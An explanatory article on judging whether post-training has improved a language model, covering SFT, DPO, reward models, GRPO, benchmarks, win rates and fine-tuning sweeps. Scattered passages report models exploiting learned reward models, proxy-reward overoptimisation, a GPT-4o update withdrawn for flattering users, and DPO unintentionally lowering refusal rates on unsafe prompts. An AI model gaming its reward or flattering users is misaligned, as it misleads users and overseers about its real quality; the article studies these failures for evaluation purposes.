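# How to judge whether post-training has improved a language model

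## Post-training and the numbers used to judge it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers train it in two phases. During pre-training the network works through a very large collection of text and adjusts its parameters so as to predict that text better. Post-training is all the training that developers do afterwards to make the model useful, for instance so that it answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions. The second phase can need far less computation than the first. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022 whose recipe many later assistants followed, Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, lists 4.9 petaflop/s-days for training on example answers and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for the pre-training of GPT-3 underneath it. (One petaflop/s-day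 is a day's work for a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.)

After each round of post-training, someone must decide whether the new model is better than the starting model, which is the model as it was before the change being judged. In formulas, the starting model is called the reference model. It may already have had some post-training. For example, if a team applies reinforcement learning to a model already fine-tuned on examples, the fine-tuned model is the starting model. The reported gain is the trained model's score minus the starting model's score, so an error in measuring either model distorts the gain.

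### How the main methods change a model

According to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, current post-training recipes typically combine supervised fine-tuning, a form of preference training, and reinforcement learning.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains to reproduce example answers. At each position, training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability that the model gives to the example's next token. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote many of the example answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). This stage used about 13,000 prompts and ran for 16 epochs, or complete passes through the examples. A model trained this way picks up the length, tone and format of the examples along with their content.

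Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model preferred. In the older form, developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). They fit it so that the probability of a labeler preferring answer 1 to answer 2 equals σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function: equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model π to maximise

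average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model. The second term is the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the answers that the trained model produces. It is zero if training has changed nothing. If the trained model gives each of its answers ten times the probability that the starting model gave it, the distance is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A large distance means that training has moved the model far, in a good direction or a bad one. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back.

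Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

for each pair of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline for both.

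Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), replaces the learned score with a program that checks each answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, the reward has two equally weighted parts. One depends on whether the final answer, which must be in a set format such as a box, is correct, and the other on whether the reasoning is between the required tags. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. In the common algorithm GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average reward more probable. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, that question contributes nothing to training, so the starting model must solve a problem at least occasionally before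 this kind of training can improve its performance on that problem. Some developers, including the *Olmo 3* (2025) team, drop the KL penalty at this stage, so nothing in the reward itself limits how far training moves the model.

The change being judged may be much smaller than a switch to a new method. A team may add a set of examples, replace the reward, or train for more epochs. The Olmo developers, for example, continued one reinforcement-learning run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as a new version. When a team changes the data and the method together, it cannot tell from one final score how much each contributed.

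### One support model and seven measures

A hypothetical broadband company wants a model to answer its customers. It has 20,000 past enquiries with replies from experienced agents, sets 1,000 of them aside, and fine-tunes an open model on the rest. The company wants customers to get their problems solved, but it cannot observe this during training, so it relies on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the goal.

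The training program computes the training loss at every step, so tracking it takes no extra computation. The loss is the average negative log-probability, in nats per token, that the model gives to the agents' replies in the training set. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of one half for each token. A falling loss means the model fits those 19,000 replies more closely, which it can do partly by memorising them.

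Validation loss is the same quantity measured on the 1,000 enquiries that the company set aside. Measuring it takes minutes for each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and needs no human work beyond the replies that already exist. Memorising the training set does not lower it. But the model writes no replies during the measurement, and the loss still depends on the agents' exact wording, so it can worsen while the model's replies improve.

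To obtain a reward, the company asks its agents to compare a few thousand pairs of replies and fits a reward model to their choices. The comparisons take weeks of staff time, but the model can then score a new reply in a fraction of a second. The score doesn't reflect anything the agents overlooked, so a courteous reply that cites a refund rule the company does not have may score well. Reward models also match human choices only roughly. The InstructGPT reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices of labelers whose comparisons were not used in training, while labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

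The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is what that score is meant to represent. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both rate generated text in place of a human reader. He connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the company trains on its reward model, it therefore also needs a held-out measure that it hasn't used for training or for choosing between versions.

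Benchmark accuracy is the share of fixed questions that the model answers correctly. The company's staff might write 400 questions with short answers, such as the fee for leaving a contract in its ninth month. A program called an answer extractor finds the final answer in the model's text so that it can be compared with the key. Writing the questions takes weeks and a run takes minutes or hours, but long answers and many tests require more computing. Evaluation took 10 to 20% of the computing budget while the Olmo developers worked out the recipe for their smaller model. Contamination, when test questions or answers appear in the training data, can raise the score without a matching gain in ability. Many requests also have no short answer to use as a key. Among the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted, classification and question answering made up about 18%, while open-ended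 writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

A benchmark also has limited headroom, which is the difference between the starting model's score and the highest possible score. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final version, the larger Olmo model improved from 95.6 to 96.2 on the mathematics test MATH and from 37.0 to 68.1 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. It could have gained at most 4.4 points on MATH. Headroom does not explain all of the difference between these gains, since the model gained about half of the available points on IFBench and only about a seventh on MATH.

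A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, either a person or a language model, prefers the new model's reply to another model's reply to the same prompt. A language-model judge can compare thousands of pairs in an hour for a modest fee, while hired readers need days. The win rate depends on the opposing model and the judge's instructions; Türkoğlu notes that the wording of the judge's prompt affected win rates in the DPO experiments. It can also fail to reflect factual errors. In another case that Türkoğlu describes, training on selected conversations raised the ratings GPT-4 gave a model for conversation, while the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, changed little.

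For expert review, the company gives 200 replies to a billing specialist and a senior technician, who check each one against the customer's account and the equipment manual. At five minutes a reply, each reader needs about two working days per version, so the company cannot do this for every checkpoint. The experts will find the invented refund rule, but they still have to guess what the customer meant and what the customer did next. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers had to guess what users meant, because the labelers had not written the prompts they judged. The team also asked labelers to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

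The user outcome is what the customer gets, here a working connection or a corrected bill. The company can estimate it by counting the customers who do not report the same fault again within a week. This count is still a proxy, because customers who give up also stop calling. Collecting enough cases takes weeks and exposes real customers to a model that may be worse. The company must also assign customers to the two models at random, because a network outage would otherwise distort the comparison. Some problems with a model appear only once real customers use it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o because it flattered users, which earlier tests had not prevented.

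### When the model may try more than once

Accuracy on one answer and accuracy on the best of several answers can differ widely. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n answers to a problem, with n at least k, and counting the c correct ones. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n answers, and C(n−c, k) of these choices contain no correct answer. Hence

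pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

for one problem, and the benchmark score is the average over problems. With n = 10 and c = 1, pass@1 is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1 and pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ gives 0.41. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low.

Their code model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Achieving the higher figure in practice requires an oracle, here a set of unit tests, to pick out a working program. Chen and colleagues point out that an autocomplete tool has no such tests and should show its user a single suggestion. The broadband customer also receives one reply, so pass@1 is closer to the goal for the support model. Pass@k at large k is more useful for finding which problems a model can solve at all, before or after training.

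### Three decisions

Choosing which checkpoint to keep means ranking the candidates. They usually share a starting model and a test, so an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change the ranking, but the measure has to be practical to run on each one. Ouyang and colleagues chose their SFT model by its reward-model score on validation prompts. The Olmo developers varied the learning rate, shortlisted checkpoints by benchmark scores, and then asked the shortlisted models informal questions. The choice also depends on whether the model will be trained further, because the best checkpoint to release may not be the best one to continue training. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that in one series of runs, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after later reinforcement learning.

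To claim that a method works is to claim that it caused the improvement, and usually that it would also help other models and tasks. Supporting that claim requires a comparison in which only the method differs, more than one starting model, and tests that played no part in the design. Lambert and colleagues divided their benchmarks into a development set and an unseen set, and did not look at the unseen scores while they were choosing data, algorithms and settings. Several starting models are needed because the same training can affect models differently. Kang and colleagues gave a Mistral model and a Qwen3 model the same sequence of training with growing numbers of SFT examples. As the number of examples grew, the Mistral model's final score rose, but the Qwen3 model's stayed the same even though its score after SFT had improved substantially.

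To decide whether to release the model, the company must know whether it is good enough for customers, how bad its worst replies are, and what has become worse, as well as how much it has improved. Reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and on French-to-English translation, and the developers recovered much of the loss by mixing pre-training text back in. The longer Olmo run gained 20 points on IFBench but lost 5 on AlpacaEval, a win-rate test judged by a language model. Averaging the two scores would hide the loss. The release decision for the support model needs expert review and a limited trial with customers, which would be far too slow for choosing among checkpoints.

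Suppose the company's fine-tuned model now wins 62% of comparisons with its starting model. The company first has to ask whether customers who get the preferred replies have their connections repaired more often, since that is its goal. It then has to ask whether the training caused the gain, or whether the starting model would have done as well with a better prompt or a fairer test. In the InstructGPT study, labelers preferred the largest trained model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

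## What the training losses do and do not measure

Training adjusts a model to lower a loss, a number computed from the probabilities the model gives to certain texts. The loss is usually the first evidence about a run. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning each use a different loss, but for each one a short calculation shows that the loss can fall while the model's answers stay the same or get worse, and can rise or stay flat while they improve.

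### Supervised fine-tuning: the probability of one wording

For a prompt x and an example reply y of T tokens, the SFT loss is

−(1/T) · Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the T positions and equals the log-probability of the whole reply.

Suppose that ten test questions each have a one-token answer. Model A gives the right token a probability of 0.6 on nine questions, and on the tenth it gives the right token 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5. Model B gives the right token 0.99 on nine questions and 0.0001 on the tenth. If both models answer with their most probable token, both get nine out of ten right. But A's loss is (9 × 0.51 + 0.92)/10 = 0.55 and B's is (9 × 0.01 + 9.21)/10 = 0.93. Nearly all of B's loss comes from one question, because −log p grows without limit as p, the probability of the right token, approaches zero, whereas an accuracy score counts all errors equally. If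 the models instead sample their answers from these probabilities, A is right 58% of the time and B 89%, so B is much more accurate despite its higher loss.

The loss can also fall while the model's most probable answers stay the same. This happens if further training raises the probability A gives the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9 on the nine questions it already gets right, which lowers its loss to 0.19.

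The loss is an average over tokens, so a token that determines whether a reply is correct counts no more than any other. For example, a support reply might have 100 tokens, one of which is the amount of a cancellation fee. If training raises the model's probability for each of the other 99 tokens from 0.80 to 0.85 but lowers its probability for the correct fee from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.18 even though the model will now usually give the wrong fee.

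The loss gives no credit for a good reply that is worded differently from the agent's. One model might spread a probability of 0.9 evenly over three correct ways of telling a customer to restart the router, including the agent's sentence, while another gives the agent's sentence 0.5 and bad advice the other 0.5. The second model has the lower loss on the agent's sentence (0.69 versus 1.20), although it gives good advice only half the time and the first does so 90% of the time. The loss at each position is also calculated with the agent's earlier words as context, so it misses the later errors of a model that makes a mistake in its first sentence and then builds on it.

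The SFT loss measures how well the model's probabilities match the data. Averaged over many examples, the loss is lowest when those probabilities equal the actual frequencies. If the router is at fault in 70% of the cases that begin alike, the best probability for "router" at that point is 0.7. A model that fits its data in this way should be well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was well calibrated after SFT, while reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data made its calibration worse. The DPO runs were unusual, however, because the rejected answer to each mathematics or trivia question was an empty string. Calibration matters to the broadband company if it wants to pass uncertain cases to a human agent.

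### The best model under a reward and a penalty

Preference training and reinforcement learning from a reward model start from a different goal, the average reward minus β times the KL distance from the starting model. An exact formula describes the model that maximises it. For a given prompt, let

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. If we put this into the goal, it becomes

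β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every model π. A KL distance is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models agree. The maximum is therefore at π = π*, whose probabilities are the starting model's multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

For example, when a customer has a faulty line, a starting model might suggest restarting the router 80% of the time, tell the customer to wait a day 15% of the time, and diagnose the line correctly 5% of the time. If the rewards for these answers are 0.8, 0 and 1 respectively, and β is 0.1, the optimum gives the correct diagnosis 32% of the time and suggests the router restart 68% of the time. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.5, it gives the diagnosis 8% of the time and suggests the restart 88% of the time. So even perfect training on a reward that ranks the answers correctly can strengthen a habit of the starting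 model, if that habit earns a fairly good reward.

A fourth answer, booking an engineer, might also deserve a reward of 1. If the starting model gives it a probability of zero, the optimum does too, since zero times e¹⁰ is zero. Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has a similar effect in practice. With β = 0.1, an answer with a probability of one in a billion needs about 2 points more reward to become as likely as one that the model gives almost always, and right-or-wrong rewards differ by only 1. Dropping the KL penalty removes this pull toward the starting model, though the model still has to produce an answer before training can reward it.

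### DPO: a margin relative to the starting model

The DPO loss follows from the same formula. When we subtract the rewards of two answers to one prompt, log Z cancels, and what remains is β times the difference between their log-ratios. Write m for log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x), the lead of the preferred answer over the rejected one in the trained model, and m₀ for the same lead in the starting model. The loss for one pair is then

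−log σ( β (m − m₀) )

Before the first update, m equals m₀, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693 for every pair, however good or bad the starting model is. After that, the loss depends only on how much the lead has changed, m − m₀.

In an example with β = 0.1, the chosen and rejected answers have log-probabilities of −60 and −40 in the starting model, and −62 and −52 after some training. The chosen answer's lead has gone from −20 to −10, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to −log σ(1) = 0.313. But the chosen answer is only about a seventh as probable as before, and the rejected answer is still about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one. Log-probabilities of −22 and −12 would give the same loss, although the chosen answer would then be far more probable than it was at the start.

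*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies how often this happens. It measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The paper proves that a pair is correctly ordered only when its loss is at most −log σ(−βm₀). This threshold is 0.127 for the pair above and 0.644 for a pair that the starting model has in the wrong order by only one nat. An average loss of 0.5 over a dataset can therefore occur with very different ranking accuracies, depending on the starting model.

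Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on pairs of dialogues that Anthropic collected, using three random seeds for each model. In the Pythia run they describe most fully, the training loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked in the wrong order. Most of the progress came from wider margins on pairs that were already right. A similar-sounding measure, reward accuracy, would not have shown this, because it counts a pair as correct if m is greater than m₀. The pair in the example therefore counts as correct.

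How many pairs should have changed order? With perfect optimisation, the lead becomes

m₀ + (1/β) · log[α/(1 − α)]

where α is the share of raters who prefer the first answer. If 75% of raters prefer the chosen answer in the example, the best lead is −20 + 11 = −9, and the wrong answer stays ahead. It would take a majority of more than 88% to reverse the order. Chen and colleagues calculated from rater votes that perfect training would give four open models a median ranking accuracy between 73% and 99%, against the 40 to 54% that they measured. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, arrived at a much lower ceiling. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, they found that the optimum would leave the rejected answer ahead in 45.5% of pairs.

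The two calculations differ mainly in the assumed strength of the preferences. When all raters agreed on a pair, Chen's team treated the preference as nearly certain. In Yang's calculation, the rewards differ by only 0.02 on average, which corresponds to a preference of 50.5%. The leads in the starting model have a standard deviation of about 47 nats, so even rewards ten times as large would make little difference. Most published preference data record only which answer won, so outsiders can rarely check how strong the preferences were.

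Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and reward-based training have different aims on such pairs. At the optimum of the penalised reward, the rejected answer remains more likely than the preferred one, while the DPO loss on a single labelled pair keeps falling as long as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The factor that scales each DPO update shrinks from 0.5 at the start of the example to 0.27 when the loss is 0.313, and to 0.12 at the point where the preferred answer would overtake the rejected one.

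A model with low ranking accuracy can still be good, however. Longer answers have lower total probability, so a model can rank a long, good answer below a short, poor one without ever writing the poor one. This partly explains why the four open models scored only 40 to 42% before a correction for length. Also, a log-probability of −40 is a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the model in the example would practically never write either answer, and its users see other text.

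In Yang and colleagues' experiments, despite the 45.5% of pairs, DPO raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 14.2% to 24.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 19.2% to 28.9% on Arena-Hard, both of which use a language-model judge. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed instructions, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 34.0%. The quality of the starting model seemed to matter. After the team deliberately damaged the model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers, DPO reached length-adjusted win rates of 15 to 17% on AlpacaEval 2, while a variant with an added margin reached 24 to 28%. These runs used a newer judge, so their win rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

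The link between the DPO loss and the win rate is generally weak. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, while the model was close to its starting point. Later, the win rate fell even as ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept declining. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia models of three sizes after training with DPO and two related losses. Among models of the same size, it found no clear relationship between the win rate and either the loss or the reward accuracy.

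### When the preferred answer becomes less probable

DPO commonly lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer, as in the fall from −60 to −62. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for training in which the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. The displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

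To rule out complicated causes, Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. When the preferred answer was "No" and the rejected one was "Never", the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

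A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each word by taking the dot product of a vector for the current context and a vector for the word. Suppose the word vectors have two components, negation and emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, −1). A DPO update that favors "No" over "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0, −1) because the negation they share cancels out. A step of length 3 leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 3 and raises "Yes" by 3. If the probabilities started at 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", "No" falls to 0.30 and "Yes" rises to 0.70. With β = 0.1, the loss still improves from 0.693 to 0.554.

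The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the preferred and rejected answers were very similar. As the DPO loss fell, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals on test prompts fell similarly. When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most in the model's internal representations, the refusal rate rose. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

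According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses account for a significant part of the displacement, so the log-probability of a long answer can fall substantially while most of its words remain about as likely as before. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) traced another cause to the loss itself. They proved that the same DPO loss results from a much weaker penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset. Under this penalty, the best model gives each of those answers at most 37% of its starting probability, as long as some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. That condition is easy to meet because a typical dataset has only two answers per prompt.

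Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries. Of the preferred summaries that became less probable during the first pass through the data, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three passes. GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the starting model in 51.8% of comparisons after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. A loss designed to resist this displacement kept the win rate near 51% throughout, which prevented the decline but barely improved on the starting model. The comparison covers one model and one dataset.

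However, a model can improve while the preferred answers lose probability. The starting model has often had SFT on these answers, so they resemble its own output. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average change in the answers' log-probability is then roughly minus the KL distance from the starting model to the trained one, so it is negative whenever training changes the model. For example, if a model gives two acceptable answers a probability of 0.5 each and training raises the better one to 0.8, the other falls to 0.2 and the average log-probability of the two falls by 0.22. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, win rates first rose as the preferred answers lost probability, and declined only after a certain point.

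Displacement does more harm when few answers are right, as with a mathematics problem, than when many wordings may work equally well, as in a customer reply. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning. In the reasoning experiments in *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), the later stages of DPO made the rejected answers far less probable but produced no sustained increase in the probability of the correct ones.

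DPO can lower the average quality of a model's answers, even when only three answers are possible. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which the three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The starting model chooses each a third of the time, so its average reward is 1. The model has a single adjustable number, and any change to it that lowers the second answer's probability raises the first's. After DPO, the probabilities are 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, which makes the best answer the least likely and reduces the average reward to 0.895. The result depends on how often each pair of answers is compared in the data. With ten comparisons of every pair, the average reward rises to 1.17. A real model has billions of adjustable numbers, but it also cannot fit every pair independently, and the loss gives more weight to the most frequent comparisons.

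### Reinforcement learning: a loss that starts at zero

In GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, each answer i gets a weight called the group-normalised advantage. If rᵢ is the reward of the answer, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, write this advantage (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

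Training maximises the average of ρᵢAᵢ, minus β times the KL distance. ρᵢ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The algorithm also limits how much a large change in ρᵢ can count. The training program minimises the negative of this quantity, called the surrogate loss.

The advantages are deviations from a mean, so they add up to zero. Before the first update, every ρ is 1 and the KL distance is 0. So if all answers have the same length, the surrogate loss is zero, however many of them are right.

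| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The model can still learn when the loss is zero, because learning depends on the slope. If two of eight answers are correct, a small update that makes those two more probable lowers the loss, so training moves in that direction. The loss dips slightly below zero. When the model then generates new answers, every ρ returns to 1 and the loss returns to β times the KL distance. If that distance grows during a successful run, the loss reported at the start of each batch slowly rises while accuracy improves.

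Differences in answer length make the loss even harder to interpret. The original method averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, which keeps the total at zero. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most software libraries now average over all the tokens in the group together. Suppose two of eight answers are right, an accuracy of 25%. If the right answers have 100 tokens each and the wrong ones 300, the loss before the first update is +0.35. If the lengths are swapped, the loss is −0.58, although accuracy is the same.

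*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect on what the model learns, because questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong receive larger advantages. When one answer in eight is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, compared with −1 for each wrong answer when four are wrong. Without the division, these values would be −0.875 and −0.5. Some later versions of the algorithm leave the division out.

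The average reward is the more informative number to follow in such a run because it rises when more answers pass the check, but it is only as reliable as the check. Gupta and Joshi note that an idealised proof that GRPO raises the success rate holds for any yes-or-no reward, so the method also amplifies wrong answers that the check accepts.

### What the losses are still good for

All three losses help detect a run that has broken down. A sudden jump, or a value that is no longer a number, usually comes from a learning rate that is too high, a damaged batch of data or a numerical error, and the team can stop the run before it wastes more computation. The team can also check the losses against their known starting values. If the DPO loss is not 0.693 at the first step, the model in training and the reference model are not the same, or the program treats them differently. In a GRPO run with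 answers of equal length, a first value other than zero suggests a similar mistake.

The SFT loss can also help compare runs of one recipe, such as two runs with different learning rates but the same data and starting model. If training loss keeps falling while validation loss rises, the model is probably memorising. Comparing different models takes more care because they may split text into tokens differently. One model might split a reply into 20 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another into 25 tokens with an average loss of 0.8. Both give the whole reply the same probability, but the second appears better because its average loss is a fifth lower.

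For DPO, a team learns more if it records the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately, and reads some new answers from the model whenever the log-probability of the chosen answers falls. In the refusal experiment, the loss would have looked fine to the end, but a few dozen new answers to unsafe prompts would have shown the problem. For reinforcement learning, a team can record average reward, KL distance and answer length, measuring the reward on a fixed set of questions because an easy batch can otherwise look like progress.

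## Fine-tuning sweeps that compare loss with later quality

Calculations show that a model with lower loss can have lower quality, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens. In a sweep, researchers fine-tune many versions of a model, changing one or two settings at a time, and compare an early measurement, such as validation loss, with the quality of the finished models. Whether the early measurement is useful depends on which versions a team compares and what it plans to do with the best one.

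### Training past the lowest validation loss

Teams usually decide when to end a fine-tuning run by early stopping. They measure validation loss at regular intervals and keep the checkpoint where it is lowest, assuming that a model whose loss has started to rise is memorising its examples and getting worse. Two influential early projects did not follow this rule because their models' answers were still improving after the loss began to rise.

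When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, validation loss indicated overfitting after one epoch. They trained for 16 epochs anyway, because training past that point raised both the reward-model score and human preference ratings. These two measures are not fully independent, since the reward model was trained on the labelers' preferences.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters for 15 epochs on 1,000 examples. They tracked perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, on 2,000 held-out answers from the Stack Exchange forums. Perplexity rose during training, but so did the grades that ChatGPT gave the model's own answers on a six-point scale. Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters behaved similarly. Lacking a reliable metric, the team picked a checkpoint by hand between the fifth and tenth epochs, using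 50 development prompts.

The LIMA result has two weaknesses. The held-out texts all came from forums, while much of the training data came from elsewhere, so some of the rise in perplexity may only mean that the model was moving away from forum style. ChatGPT, which graded the answers, was also told to give the top grade only to those with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, which a model can learn to produce without becoming more helpful. Both projects compared shorter and longer training, so they don't show whether loss can help a team choose among, say, several learning rates.

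### Ranking versions of one model

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied that question with four tasks from customers of Baseten, where all three work. They call the tasks support, leasing, docs and security. Each has its own test, such as the share of support replies that follow the instructions or the share of leasing answers without a critical error. GPT-5.5 graded the outputs.

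For the main comparison, the team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples per task for one epoch, with a range of learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples used for each update). They used both full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's parameters, and LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This gave 224 fine-tuned models, each of which answered 200 test prompts. The team dropped four models whose output ran on without ending.

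They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between validation loss and judged score. A value of −1 means that a lower loss always goes with a higher score, and 0 means no relation. With the starting model, dataset and training method held fixed, the correlation ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model. If the losses and scores are roughly bell-shaped, the version with the lower loss also has the higher score in about 63% of random pairs for full fine-tuning and about 85% for LoRA.

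The relation held in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, method and dataset. The two exceptions were full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on leasing and on support. Each had only eight versions with very similar losses, and the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.13. So loss is probably more useful for separating well-tuned runs from badly tuned ones than for choosing among good ones. In the team's larger sweep of nine models, 38 of 1,008 planned runs, all using LoRA at the highest learning rate, failed to improve on the starting model's validation loss and could be rejected without a judge.

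Small differences in loss between training methods were much less informative. Muon, a newer optimiser (the rule that turns each batch into a parameter update), matched or beat the usual one, AdamW, on best validation loss on all four datasets. The gap was at most 0.012 nats, and the judged scores were too close to separate with a 200-answer test. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA on loss in all 72 direct comparisons, but in a later experiment with different numbers of epochs, LoRA generally did as well or better on the customers' tasks.

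Loss also failed to rank models from different families correctly. The team compared the nine starting models before any fine-tuning, six from the Qwen3 family and three from Llama. Within each family, models with lower loss scored higher on every dataset, but when the team pooled the families, the correlation between loss and score weakened to −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen3 models of similar size but still scored lower. Differences in tokenization can't easily explain this, because Llama splits the same answers into fewer tokens or nearly the same number, which would tend to raise its average loss. However, the sample included only three Llama models, and the team did not repeat the comparison on fine-tuned models.

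Another candidate for an early predictor was flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the parameters shift slightly. Some theories predict that flatter solutions generalise better. Among the nine starting models, the correlation between flatness and judged quality was 0.90 in magnitude. But larger models were both flatter and higher-scoring, and once the team allowed for model size, the correlation fell to about 0.15. A sweep over models of very different sizes can make almost any measure that grows with size look like a good predictor. Among fine-tuned versions of one model, flatness did not reliably add anything to what the loss already showed about the trained task.

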